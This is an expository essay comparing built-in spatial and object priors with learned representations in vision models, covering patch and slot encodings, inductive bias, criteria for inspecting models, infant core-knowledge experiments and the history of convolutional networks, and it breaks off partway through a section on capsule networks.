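# Innate spatial and object priors versus learned representations in vision models

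## What built-in structure is, and what it means to inspect a vision model

A vision model is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in images or video and produces an output such as a label, a map of distances, an answer to a question, or a command for a robot's arm. Engineers build assumptions about space and objects into some models before training. They may wire a network so that neighbouring pixels interact first, or force it to describe each scene as a short list of things. Other models start with few such assumptions and learn whatever structure they have from very large collections of pictures. Psychologists have an older, related dispute about infants, in which "innate" describes what an organism has without learning it from experience. For a network, the word is only an analogy and refers to structure that the designers fix in advance. Much of the debate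 about built-in structure has been about learning speed and performance. Whether it also makes a model easier for a person to inspect is a separate and less settled question.

### One scene, two encodings

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, compared two ways of encoding pictures of scenes such as a red cube beside a blue ball. The first uses DINOv2, a widely used network that learned from images without labels. It divides the picture into a grid of 256 square patches and produces a vector (an ordered list) of 384 numbers for each, or 98,304 numbers in all. This is a dense representation, meaning that it has one vector per patch and no division into objects. The second uses DINOSAURv2, an object-centric model that condenses the patch vectors into seven slots of 256 numbers each, or 1,792 numbers in all.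 Slots are vectors that compete to describe parts of a scene, so that each may come to stand for one object. The study's computer-generated scenes held at most six objects, and the seventh slot was for the background.

Suppose someone wants to find the cube's position and colour from the numbers alone. With patches, the vectors come in grid order and each belongs to a fixed square of the picture, but nothing marks which vectors belong to the cube. The person has to find that group first, and decide what to do about squares on the cube's edge that are half cube and half table. The colour is somewhere in the 384 numbers, probably spread over many of them, and none of them is labelled "red".

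With slots there are only seven candidates, and if the model has worked as intended, one of them is the cube. Slots have no fixed order, so the cube may occupy the second slot for this picture and the sixth for the next. A scene with two objects also leaves extra slots, which may divide the table, or even the cube, between them. The cube's colour is still unlabelled, and the grid no longer gives its position. The person must recover the position from the slot's 256 unlabelled numbers, or from a map the slot mechanism also produces, which shows how much each patch contributed to each slot.

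### Training and inductive bias

A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which mean nothing before training. During training, a program feeds the network examples, scores the output with a formula called the objective, and slightly adjusts the weights to improve the score. The trained network encodes each input as a pattern of internal numbers, called a representation.

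Training examples alone cannot determine what a network should do with a new picture. If every cube in the training set is red and every ball is blue, then "red things are cubes" and "things with flat faces are cubes" both fit the data, but they give different answers for a blue cube. Whatever leads a network to favour one rule over the other is called an inductive bias, or prior. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts his proof that a learner with no such basis cannot do better than memorise. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) concludes from the "no free lunch" theorem that every learning algorithm generalises better on some kinds of data and worse on others. A vision model with no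 bias would therefore be useless on new pictures, so the remaining questions are how much structure a model starts with, what kind it is, and where the designers put it.

Some biases are rules and others are preferences. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the convolutional network, long the standard design for images, as the typical hard bias. Its designers start from a layer in which every input connects to every output, remove the connections between distant pixels, and make the remaining ones share the same weights at every location. The result should be translation equivariance: if the cube moves to the left in the picture, its representation moves to the left in the same way. A soft bias leaves every solution open and makes some of them cheaper. Wilson's running example fits a curve f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxʲ to some points by minimising

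−log p(y | f(x)) + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1.

The first term measures how badly the curve fits. The second penalizes every coefficient, with a larger penalty for higher powers of x. When the points lie on a straight line, infinitely many wiggly curves also pass through all of them, and the penalty selects the line. The fit can still use higher powers when the points follow a curve.

A network designed with a hard bias may still lack the matching property after training. Wilson reports a finding by Gruver and colleagues that some transformers, which have much weaker built-in assumptions about images, end up more translation equivariant than convolutional networks. This happens because aliasing, the distortion that arises when a network samples an image too coarsely, breaks the symmetry that the convolutional design was meant to enforce. Finding out what structure a trained model has therefore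 requires inspecting the trained model as well as its architecture.

Training adds structure as well as the architecture does. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, count the order of training examples, the optimisation method and data augmentation among the things that constrain what a network learns. Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training pictures, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) treats it as a bias because someone has to know which alterations are harmless. The training objective matters just as much. If it rewards a network for giving the same vector to a photograph and to a recoloured copy, the network learns to discard colour, and a person who later looks for the cube's redness may find very little of it. These biases can't be added up on a common scale. According to *Language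 Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), researchers still lack descriptors for comparing the biases of two architectures precisely without running both.

### Patches and attention

DINOv2 is a vision transformer (ViT), a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language processing with as few changes as they could in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Cutting an image of H by W pixels into squares P pixels on a side gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 image cut into 14 by 14 patches gives 256. The network flattens each patch's pixel values into a list, multiplies it by a learned matrix to get the patch's vector, and adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, which is different for each position in the image. The position embeddings carry no information about the grid at the start of training, so the network has to learn from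 the data that, in this example, patch 17 lies directly below patch 1.

The patch vectors then pass through a stack of layers whose central operation is attention. From every patch vector the layer computes three others, using three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying the query of patch i with the key of patch j, entry by entry, and summing gives a score for that pair. The layer turns the scores for patch i into positive weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values:

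aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Suppose the network has learned matrices that make the query of one red patch match the keys of other red patches. A patch on the cube's left face then draws most of its new content from the rest of the cube and little from the ball. The formula does not include the distance between patches. Shuffling the patches would produce the same outputs in shuffled order, so the network needs position embeddings to represent where each patch is in the image.

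This freedom complicates the search for the cube. From the first layer on, any patch can take in information from any other. By the last layer, the vector at the cube's position may therefore contain information about the ball, and the vector for a patch of bare table may contain information about both.

A ViT still has some built-in image structure, so it differs from a convolutional network in degree. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) point to two remnants of this structure. The network applies the same weights at every location, and cutting the image into squares favours locality, the assumption that nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones.

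### Four criteria for inspection

Engineers who deploy critical software can review the paths through its code, but they cannot review a neural network this way, so they might miss what it relies on. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, which presents a method for visualizing what a network's internal activity responds to, describes a network that told woks from frying pans partly by the presence of noodles. Adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled it 45% of the time.

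A model can also score well without an accurate picture of the world. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan without having learned a coherent street map. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. Inspecting the model's internal map might have revealed this weakness, which its test scores did not. Another reason to inspect models comes from work on language models at the AI company Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people who read only the output catch less.

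Inspectability is how easily, completely and reliably a person can find out what a representation encodes and how the model uses it. The four criteria are whether the person can locate the information, understand it, be sure they haven't missed anything relevant, and show that the model uses it.

Locating information is harder than establishing that it exists. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina. The retina's output contains what an animal needs to tell one object from another, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. Researchers therefore often ask whether a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers recovers a property. They test this with a probe, a small model trained to read the property from another model's activity. For the cube, locating "red" means identifying the patches or the slot that carry it, and the combination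 of entries within them.

An observer can know exactly where a neuron is in a vision model and still not understand what it represents. Anthropic (2023) described many single neurons as responding to mixtures of unrelated things, including one in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find units with cleaner meanings. They re-express a network's activity as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. But some neurons that seem to mix unrelated things may have a single meaning that observers have missed. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, proposed that a much-cited neuron for foxes' faces and car fronts detects pointed things. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's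 face or a snail's shell.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. Completeness is the third criterion, and probably the hardest to meet. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines it as including every component that the model uses for the behaviour in question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a test that replaces everything outside the proposed explanation with baseline values and checks whether the behaviour survives. For example, an experimenter could keep the entries that supposedly carry the cube's colour, overwrite the rest with values from other pictures, and ask the model for the colour. A wrong answer would show that the explanation had left something out, but a right answer wouldn't prove it complete, because a second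 copy of "red" might sit in the table's patches and take over in other circumstances. A complete explanation may also be too large for anyone to follow.

Finally, a model may carry information that it never uses. Baker and colleagues point out that an internal state can be relevant to a system's goals and easy to decode, yet have no effect on what the system does. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a stricter definition by the philosopher Harding, under which a state represents a property only if the system uses that information for its task. A successful probe doesn't show use, so researchers have to intervene on the model. For example, they can change the entries for "red" to the values they have for a green cube and check whether the model's answer changes to green.

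### Three claims about built-in structure

Arguments for built-in structure tend to conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that a model needs the structure to learn, that it performs better with the structure, and that the structure makes it easier for people to interpret.

Battaglia and colleagues call biases towards entities and relations an essential ingredient of human-like intelligence. They cite, among others, the research behind core knowledge, the hypothesis that humans and other animals are born with specialised systems for objects, space, number and agents. The direct test of whether a structure is essential is to remove it and see whether learning fails. Nguyen and colleagues removed locality by treating every pixel as its own patch, and the model still learned. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the accuracy of a small ViT rose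 from 83.7% with patches of 2 by 2 pixels to 86.4% with single pixels. Using single pixels takes far more computation, because a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 50,176 tokens instead of 256, and attention scores every pair. Removing locality and shared weights together was not yet feasible. Even if shared weights turn out to be indispensable, that would not show whether convolutional networks or ViTs are more accurate, since both have them, and a person inspecting the model would still face 384 unlabelled numbers per patch.

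A structure can also help without being necessary. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained without strong regularisation on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With about 300 million training images, the best ViT reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same data. Convolution therefore helped when data were scarce. These results compare accuracy without interpreting the networks' internal vectors, so they don't show which network is easier to interpret.

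An experiment by Kapl and colleagues comes close to isolating the remaining claim. They trained small transformers to answer questions about a scene from either patches or slots, then tested them on objects with combinations of shape, size and material that were absent from training. On CLEVRTex, a dataset of textured shapes, a two-layer transformer using patches scored 69.5%, 58.8% and 50.0% as the training sets became less varied. Using slots instead added 7.0, 12.3 and 5.6 points. With five layers, the patch scores rose to 85.4%, 70.3% and 55.4%, and using slots changed them by only −2.9, +3.0 and +0.1 points.

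DINOSAURv2 computes its slots from the patch vectors, so the slots cannot contain any fact about a scene that the patches lack. The slots made the facts easier to extract, though a larger reader could mostly extract them from the patches itself. Compressing the patches into seven vectors by ordinary attention lowered the small reader's scores by 1.2 to 4.8 points, so the small number of vectors does not explain the gain from slots. The effect was far weaker in the other two simulated worlds, where slots changed the small reader's accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 points. The reader in all these tests was itself a trained network, which could use a slot's 256 numbers without anyone knowing what they meant. Its scores therefore indicate how easily a machine can extract the information, but not whether a person could understand it.

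## Infant experiments and the core knowledge hypothesis, from 1983

Psychologists who want to know what a human mind starts with have to test infants as young as they can and infer the rest, whereas an engineer can remove a structure from a network, retrain it and see what is lost. For much of the twentieth century, the standard account came from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that infants build the idea of an object slowly, through their own actions. He noticed that infants under about nine months make no attempt to lift a cloth off a toy they have just watched disappear under it, although they can lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that for a young infant, a hidden object has stopped existing. From 1983 onwards, experiments that measured looking instead of reaching produced very different results, which led to the core knowledge hypothesis.

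### The rod and the screen

Infants look less and less at a display they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation, and they usually look longer when something new replaces it. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, used this to test what infants of about four months see when a block hides the middle of a rod. Sixteen infants watched the rod slide from side to side behind the block until their looking time had fallen by half. The experimenters then removed the block and showed them, in turn, a whole rod and two short rods with a gap between them. An infant who had seen the two visible ends as one object should find the gap surprising. At the first showing, looking time rose by 32.2 seconds for the broken rod and by 0.6 seconds for the whole one. Sixteen other infants had first seen a display in which only the top end moved. Their looking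 time rose by about eight seconds for each test display, so infants do not simply prefer broken rods. The effect was large but came mainly from the first pair of test trials.

The result depended on movement. When the rod stood still behind the block, infants' looking time afterwards rose by similar amounts for the whole rod (3.5 seconds) and the broken one (4.6 seconds). Adults judged the ends of the same stationary rod to be connected, but the infants made no use of the ends' matching colour and alignment. Nor did they need these cues when the parts moved together. When a rod and a differently shaped polygon moved together behind the block, infants again looked much longer at the version with a gap. Kellman and Spelke suggested that humans may begin life with the notion that the world consists of things that hold together and move as units. They thought Piaget's account unlikely because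 four-month-olds can barely reach for objects, let alone search for them. The results also counted against the Gestalt view that object perception comes from a general preference for simple, regular forms.

In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman studied infants' responses to objects that were completely out of sight. They habituated 21 infants to a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, then stood a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full arc, then returned to reveal the box still in place. (The experimenters used a one-way mirror to switch unnoticed to a second screen with no box behind it.) Infants who had forgotten the box should have looked longer at the possible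 event, because the shorter swing was new to them. The infants instead looked reliably longer at the impossible event. Another 22 infants showed no overall preference when the box stood to one side of the screen's path.

Comparing a possible event with a matched impossible one became known as violation of expectation, and researchers have since applied the method to neural networks. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the screen test with younger infants and found the same preference at four and a half months, and at three and a half months among those who habituated quickly. Baillargeon and colleagues proposed that such infants don't search under cloths because they cannot yet perform one action to make another possible.

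### Rats and toddlers in rectangular rooms

The evidence about space began with rats. In 1986 the psychologist Ken Cheng let rats find food in a rectangular box, then moved them to an identical box with the food buried in the same place. He also rotated the boxes, so the rats had to use the box itself to work out which way they were facing. A rectangle's shape narrows the search to two places, the correct one and its match when the box is turned 180 degrees. One white wall and the smells, textures and patterns in the corners distinguished the two. Margules and Gallistel (1988) report in *Heading in the rat* that Cheng's rats dug in one of these places about 80% of the time, but roughly half of those digs were in the wrong one. The rats could perceive the corner panels, because they used a panel as a marker when the food always lay in front of it. Margules and Gallistel repeated the test with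 every cue from outside the box removed, and none of their rats reliably told one end from the other. Cheng proposed a "geometric module", a mechanism that takes in the shape of the surroundings and ignores everything else.

Hermer and Spelke tested humans on the task in *A geometric process for spatial reorientation in young children* (1994), and their longer report, *Modularity and development* (1996), gives the counts. Each of 16 children aged 18 to 24 months watched a parent hide a toy in a corner of a small white rectangular room. The parent then covered the child's eyes and turned the child around at least four times before the child searched. Over their first three trials, the children searched the correct corner 19 times out of 48, the diagonally opposite corner 19 times and the other two corners 10 times. Bright blue cloth over one short wall distinguished the correct corner from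 the opposite one, but the children then chose the correct corner 15 times, the opposite corner 25 times and the others 8 times. Adults with the blue wall chose correctly 46 times out of 48.

Later work suggests that the geometric module is less closed to other information. When Nardini and colleagues (2008) redesigned the task so that it no longer favoured geometric solutions, children of 18 to 24 months used the colour of the walls. Young children also use a coloured wall when the rectangular room is large. Chicks, pigeons and fish readily combine shape with colour, according to Cheng and Newcombe's review, *Geometry, Features, and Orientation in Vertebrate Animals*. Sensitivity to the shape of the surroundings is common among vertebrates, but the claim that this system cannot use other information holds only under some conditions. *Getting Our Bearings*, a symposium on reorientation, treats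 the geometric module as one of several competing explanations.

### Spelke's principles and the argument for innateness

Elizabeth Spelke summarized the object experiments in a short list of rules. *Principles of Object Perception* (Spelke, 1990) lists four: cohesion, boundedness, rigidity and no action at a distance. *Initial knowledge* (Spelke, 1994) reduces them to three. Objects move as connected, bounded units (cohesion), they move on connected, unobstructed paths (continuity), and they affect each other's motion if and only if they touch (contact). Continuity in this version includes solidity, the rule that two objects cannot occupy the same place at once, which the screen experiment tests.

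She gives two main arguments that infants do not learn these rules. The first is that infants lack the knowledge that experience would teach most readily. Every infant sees unsupported things fall and moving things keep going. Yet when a ball rolled out of sight, six-month-olds looked longer if it seemed to have passed through an obstacle, but not if it turned up somewhere it could have reached only by veering off course for no reason. The second argument is that a learner must be able to pick out objects before it can learn anything about them. To discover that unsupported objects fall, a child must already treat the thing that loses its support and the thing that falls as the same thing. If infants use cohesion, continuity and contact to pick out objects in the first place, they could not have learned those rules by watching objects.

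Neither step is conclusive. Continuity has no exceptions among everyday objects, whereas supported, thrown and floating things seem to break the rule that things fall. Spelke takes this reliability as a reason to think that natural selection built continuity in, but a statistical learner would also find a rule without exceptions easier to learn. The second step assumes that infants have no cruder way to start, such as grouping whatever moves together and refining the groups later. A learner that began without any rules about objects and learned to pick objects out of raw video would show that the assumption is false in general. Experimenters can now look for such a learner among neural networks, though finding one would not prove that infants learn the same way.

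A four-month-old has had hundreds of hours of visual experience. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, note that success a few months after birth is compatible with early learning or with an unlearned ability, whether present from birth or slower to mature. Newborns are the obvious group to test, and they failed the original task. In experiments by Alan Slater and colleagues, newborns who had watched the moving rod responded as if they had seen two separate pieces. Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin found in 1995 that two-month-olds could succeed if the block hid less of the rod.

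This looks like learning within the first weeks, but newborns also see motion poorly. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, a summary of her 2022 book, cites an experiment in which newborns did perceive a whole rod when it moved in rapid jumps. The superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old structure below the cortex, processes that kind of motion. On this reading, the ability is present at birth, but newborns cannot yet apply it to smooth motion. The result weakens the case for learning, but it also suggests that the newborn's ability is narrower than a general belief about objects, since it appears only with one special kind of input.

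The evidence of unlearned ability is stronger for depth, because experimenters can raise other animals in the dark. Eleanor Gibson's "visual cliff" is a glass-covered platform with a surface just below the glass on one side and far below it on the other. Rats that had never seen light avoided the deep side at once. Cats raised in the dark walked onto both sides at first, but began to avoid the deep side after a few days in the light, even though they had always been safe on the glass. More recently, researchers have recorded waves of activity in mice before the onset of vision. These waves start in the retina and resemble the flow of images past a moving animal. A brain could tune itself on such activity, in which case its sense of depth would come from something like training on data that the body generates. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) give this sort of reason in *How do babies come to know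 what babies know?* when they object that calling knowledge an innate product of evolution leaves its development unexplained. Chicks allow a cleaner test of object knowledge, because experimenters can control everything a chick sees from hatching.

### Simpler explanations of longer looking

All the infant results above, apart from the search tasks, rely on how long infants look, and infants look longer for many reasons. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) returned to the rotating screen and habituated 36 infants to one of three events: a full rotation with no block, a rotation that stopped at a block, or a full rotation seemingly through a block. They then tested every infant on all three events and on a short rotation with no block. They concluded that preferences for novel and familiar displays determined the looking times.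 Infants who have not finished taking in a display often prefer to keep seeing it, and the impossible event in the 1985 experiment repeated the familiar full rotation. The 1985 control group provides some evidence against this explanation, because those infants had seen just as many full rotations and showed no overall preference for them. But control infants who saw the full rotation first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials, so something other than impossibility was affecting looking times.

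Marshall Haith made a different objection in 1998. An infant's visual system might hold a fading sensory trace of the box, and a screen passing through that trace could attract attention even if the infant had no belief about hidden objects. Later experimenters added a delay of three or four minutes before the test trials and made sure that infants never saw the visible and the hidden object together. Five-month-olds still responded appropriately. A sensory trace is unlikely to last that long, so Haith's objection is now much weaker.

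In 1997, Yuko Munakata and colleagues offered a third view. They argued that infants do represent hidden objects, but that this knowledge comes in degrees. They trained a neural network to predict its next input as a barrier passed in front of a ball. To predict that the ball would reappear, the network had to keep some trace of it in its internal activity, and this trace grew stronger and lasted longer with training. The network's predictions stood for looking, and even a weak trace could affect them. A second output stood for reaching. It learned later or more slowly, so it needed a stronger trace to work. The same network could therefore pass the looking measure while failing the reaching one. The researchers also tested seven-month-olds who had learned an action that brought a toy within reach. The infants retrieved the toy more often from behind a transparent screen than from behind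 an opaque one, although the action was the same. Clumsy planning, the explanation Baillargeon and colleagues favoured, can't account for this difference by itself.

The simulation shows that a network with no built-in rule of object permanence can learn to represent a hidden object through prediction. But in its tiny artificial world, the inputs already marked the ball and the barrier separately, so the simulation does not address Spelke's second step, about how a learner picks out objects.

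### Three kinds of innateness, and their counterparts in a network

Nativists and empiricists agree that some structure is innate but disagree about what kind, as Colombo (2017) explains in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*. Empiricists propose a few general-purpose learning mechanisms that work on any subject matter. Nativists add mechanisms or bodies of knowledge that are specific to a subject, such as physical objects or grammar. Finding that a mind has a prior doesn't settle the disagreement, because the prior may have come from experience. People tend to interpret shaded shapes as if light came from above, and so did chickens raised in cages lit from below, which suggested that the assumption is innate. But adults shifted their assumed light source sideways after touching objects that contradicted it, and in children the assumption gains weight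 only gradually.

*Rethinking Innateness* (1996), by Jeffrey Elman, Elizabeth Bates and four colleagues, separates three things that genes might fix. Genes might fix representations, by setting the strengths of particular connections in the brain and so the knowledge those connections encode. They might fix architecture, which includes the types of neuron, the number of layers and which regions connect to which, while experience sets the connection strengths. They might also fix timing, which is when parts of the system grow or become able to learn. Elman and colleagues doubted that innate representations are common in the cortex. They argued that the genome is far too small to specify so many connections, and that cortical tissue transplanted to a new region early in life takes on much of that region's function.

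A convolution is innate architecture in this sense, because training still determines whether its shared weights detect edges, fur or anything else. Slots are also innate architecture, because the competition between them does not encode that objects are solid or that they persist behind a screen. A slot model is therefore much less nativist than Spelke's theory, and an empiricist could accept it. A training schedule, such as showing a network short, simple clips before long ones, corresponds to innate timing. Elman reported in 1993 that a network learned complex sentences only if its memory span started small and grew, although Douglas Rohde and David Plaut later found that starting small was unnecessary.

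In a neural network, the counterpart of an innate representation would be weights set by hand or a built-in rule such as "no two objects share a location". These should be the easiest to inspect, because the designers chose their content. If the designers specify only the architecture, they know where certain information can go but still have to find out what the network has learned to represent there.

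### Knowledge or perception

Spelke's current position is broader than the one she held in 1994. The *Précis* describes at least six core systems, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. She places them between perception and belief because they work from birth, automatically and unconsciously, as perception does, but concern abstract properties that nobody can sense directly, such as the solidity of an object that the infant hasn't touched, as beliefs do. Some critics want more innate structure than this. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) defend innate concepts and consider a framework of six systems too restrictive.

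Bai, Hafri and colleagues (2025), in *Core Perception*, accept that these early representations probably owe much to genes, but argue that many of them belong to perception rather than cognition. Their evidence comes largely from adults, whose vision also represents objects as persisting, cohesive, solid and causally connected. In adults these processes are fast and automatic, depend on specific sensory inputs, interact with other perceptual processes, and continue regardless of what the person believes. If infants have the same processes, an infant who looks longer at the impossible screen may be seeing something odd, much as an adult sees a visual illusion, without reasoning about the objects.

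The two sides agree on a good deal, since Spelke also describes core systems as automatic and unconscious, but they differ over whether representing a hidden or untouched thing can count as seeing it. Spelke's *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024) records that commentators on her book had already questioned the borders between core knowledge, perception and thought. The perceptual view makes it more reasonable to look for representations of solidity and persistence in a network's image-processing layers, and not only in the parts that plan or answer questions.

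### Working out a format from errors

No one can observe an infant's object representations directly, and asking adults about theirs does not help much. When Hermer and Spelke questioned 12 of their adult subjects about the all-white room, only two mentioned its shape, one of them after prompting, and many believed that they had searched at random. Psychologists therefore infer representations from mistakes. If the toddlers had remembered nothing about the room, they would have searched all four corners equally. If they had used a record that included the blue wall, they would have gone to the right corner. They confused only two diagonally opposite corners, as they would if they had used a record of wall lengths and of left and right.

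The same errors can fit more than one format of representation, so experimenters look for cases where the candidates predict different results. Some computational models explained reorientation without geometry, proposing that the child matches contours in the current view to those in a remembered image. Lee and Spelke (2011), in *Young children reorient by computing layout geometry*, tested this and found that children could reorient using surfaces that barely stood out from the floor and produced only faint edges in the image. The children failed to use bold changes in brightness on surfaces with no distinctive three-dimensional shape, although these should have been easy to use if they were matching images.

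Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) put infants in a moving chair to separate the motion of a partly hidden rod from the motion of its image on the retina. When an infant moves, the image of a stationary rod can sweep across the retina, and the image of a moving rod can stay still. The infants perceived the rod's two visible ends as connected only when the rod itself was moving, so their visual systems must have corrected for the infants' own motion before grouping surfaces into objects.

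In 1996 Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds two different objects that came out from behind a screen one at a time and went back. When the screen came down, the infants were no more surprised to see one object than two. They could tell a toy duck from a truck, but apparently did not use the difference to work out how many objects there were. Infants this age seem to define an object by its motion and location, with colour and kind playing little part.

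Limits on number are perhaps the clearest evidence of the format in which infants represent objects. Lisa Feigenson, Susan Carey and Marc Hauser reported in 2002 that infants of 10 and 12 months, after watching an experimenter put crackers into two containers, crawled to the larger amount when the choice was one against two or two against three. With two against four, they chose at random. The ratio is the same as in one against two, so infants using a rough sense of quantity would have done equally well on both. They would fail at two against four if they kept a separate record of each cracker and had room for only about three per container. An object-centric network has much the same format, except that its designers choose the number of slots.

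## From convolution to vision transformers: image structure built in and then removed, 1980 to 2021

In 1980, three years before the rod experiment, the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima described the neocognitron, a layered network that searched for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this kind to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. A larger one, AlexNet, succeeded so clearly in 2012 that convolutional networks became the standard design for images. In 2020 the vision transformer dropped most of their built-in structure. The researchers mostly wanted accuracy, but their experiments also provide evidence on how well a network's design predicts what it does after training.

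### How a convolution works

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of number grids, called channels. A colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. The layer also has filters, each a small block of weights that covers, say, 3 by 3 positions in every incoming channel. It places a filter over one spot, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter along by one position and repeats the sum until it has covered the whole grid. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the input matches the filter. For a single channel, the value at position p is

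r(p) = Σᵤ w(u) · x(p + u)

where x is the input, w is the filter and u runs over the nine offsets. Because the weights are the same at every p, moving the cube in the picture moves its sums by the same amount. In symbols, with f for the whole layer, this is translation equivariance:

f(shift x) = shift f(x)

The sum of all the values in a feature map is then the same wherever the cube is. This second property, an output that does not change when the input shifts, is called translation invariance.

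Local filters and shared weights also greatly reduce the number of weights in a layer. If a layer has 64 input channels and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 map, connecting each of its 65,536 inputs to each of its 65,536 outputs takes about 4.3 billion weights. With local 3 × 3 filters, each output depends on only 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 inputs, which reduces the total to about 38 million. Sharing the weights across all 1,024 positions reduces it to 36,864.

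This design makes the network easier to inspect because each feature map is laid out like the image. A high value near the top left corner of a channel comes from something near the top left of the image. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, uses this layout to match channels with labelled regions of photographs.

### How stride and padding break the design

Fukushima claimed that shifting a pattern did not affect the neocognitron's final response. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that this is not true of modern networks. They shifted 1,000 photographs by one pixel, a change people cannot see, and counted how often a network's top label changed. With ordinary crops, the label from ResNet50, a popular 50-layer convolutional network, changed 6% or 14% of the time, depending on which of two software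 libraries supplied the trained network. With shrunken photographs on a black background, the figures were 20% and 29%.

Stride makes convolutional networks sensitive to small shifts in an image. To save computation, most networks move some filters two positions at a time, which halves the width and height of the map. With a stride of two, a filter that responds only when a cube's corner lies exactly at its centre detects a corner on an even pixel but misses one on an odd pixel. Strides multiply across layers, and in one network that Azulay and Weiss tested, the combined factor was 60, so they expected exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. Classifiers that read the early layers changed their answers less than 5% of the time after a one-pixel shift, and those that read deeper layers changed more often. Someone inspecting the network therefore loses the most precision in the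 later layers, which are also the most likely to represent whole objects.

Engineers have tried two ways to make networks less sensitive to shifts. One is to blur a map before shrinking it. This would solve the problem if networks only added and multiplied, but they also set low values to zero, which can undo the benefit. In one worked example, a spot and its shifted copy still have equal totals after blurring and sampling, but applying a threshold of five leaves a total of zero for one and six for the other. The other way is to train on shifted copies, but networks learned to ignore shifts mainly for pictures that resembled the training set. In ImageNet, for instance, nearly all Tibetan terriers appear in centred close-ups. A network with no stride was perfectly invariant to shifts on small pictures and about as accurate as one with stride, but it requires too much computation to be practical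 for large pictures.

Padding causes a different failure. In principle, a convolutional network detects a pattern without registering where in the image it is, but padding gives the network that information. A filter at the edge of an image extends past the border, so engineers usually surround the image with zeros. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, trained a small probe to output the same smooth left-to-right gradient for every photograph, which it could do only if its input carried absolute position. Given raw pixels, the probe failed, and its output had a rank correlation of only 0.012 with the true gradient. Given the internal maps of a large ResNet, it scored 0.933, and with those of VGG, an older network, 0.742. Removing the zeros from VGG lowered the score to 0.381. Filters at the border respond to the artificial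 edge, and later layers spread that signal inwards.

Position information is useful to networks. A VGG trained with padding to label every pixel of a photograph scored 23.1% on a measure of overlap with the correct regions, against 12.3% for one trained without it, though removing padding also shrinks the feature maps, which may account for part of the drop. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that position information survives even when each map is averaged down to a single number, because the network encodes it across different channels. A channel that seems to represent fur may therefore partly represent fur on the left of the image, which someone inspecting the architecture would have no reason to suspect.

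### Capsule networks

Many convolutional networks also use pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. This discards the exact position of each part, which is some of the evidence that the parts belong together. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wanted a network that would keep this information and describe each image as a tree of parts and wholes. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, built one from capsules, groups of neurons whose joint output is a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a particular object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and angle.

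Suppose one capsule detects the left face of a cube and another detects the top. Each multiplies its vector uᵢ by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ to predict the pose of the whole cube, and the cube's capsule takes a weighted sum of the predictions:

ûⱼ|ᵢ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûⱼ|ᵢ

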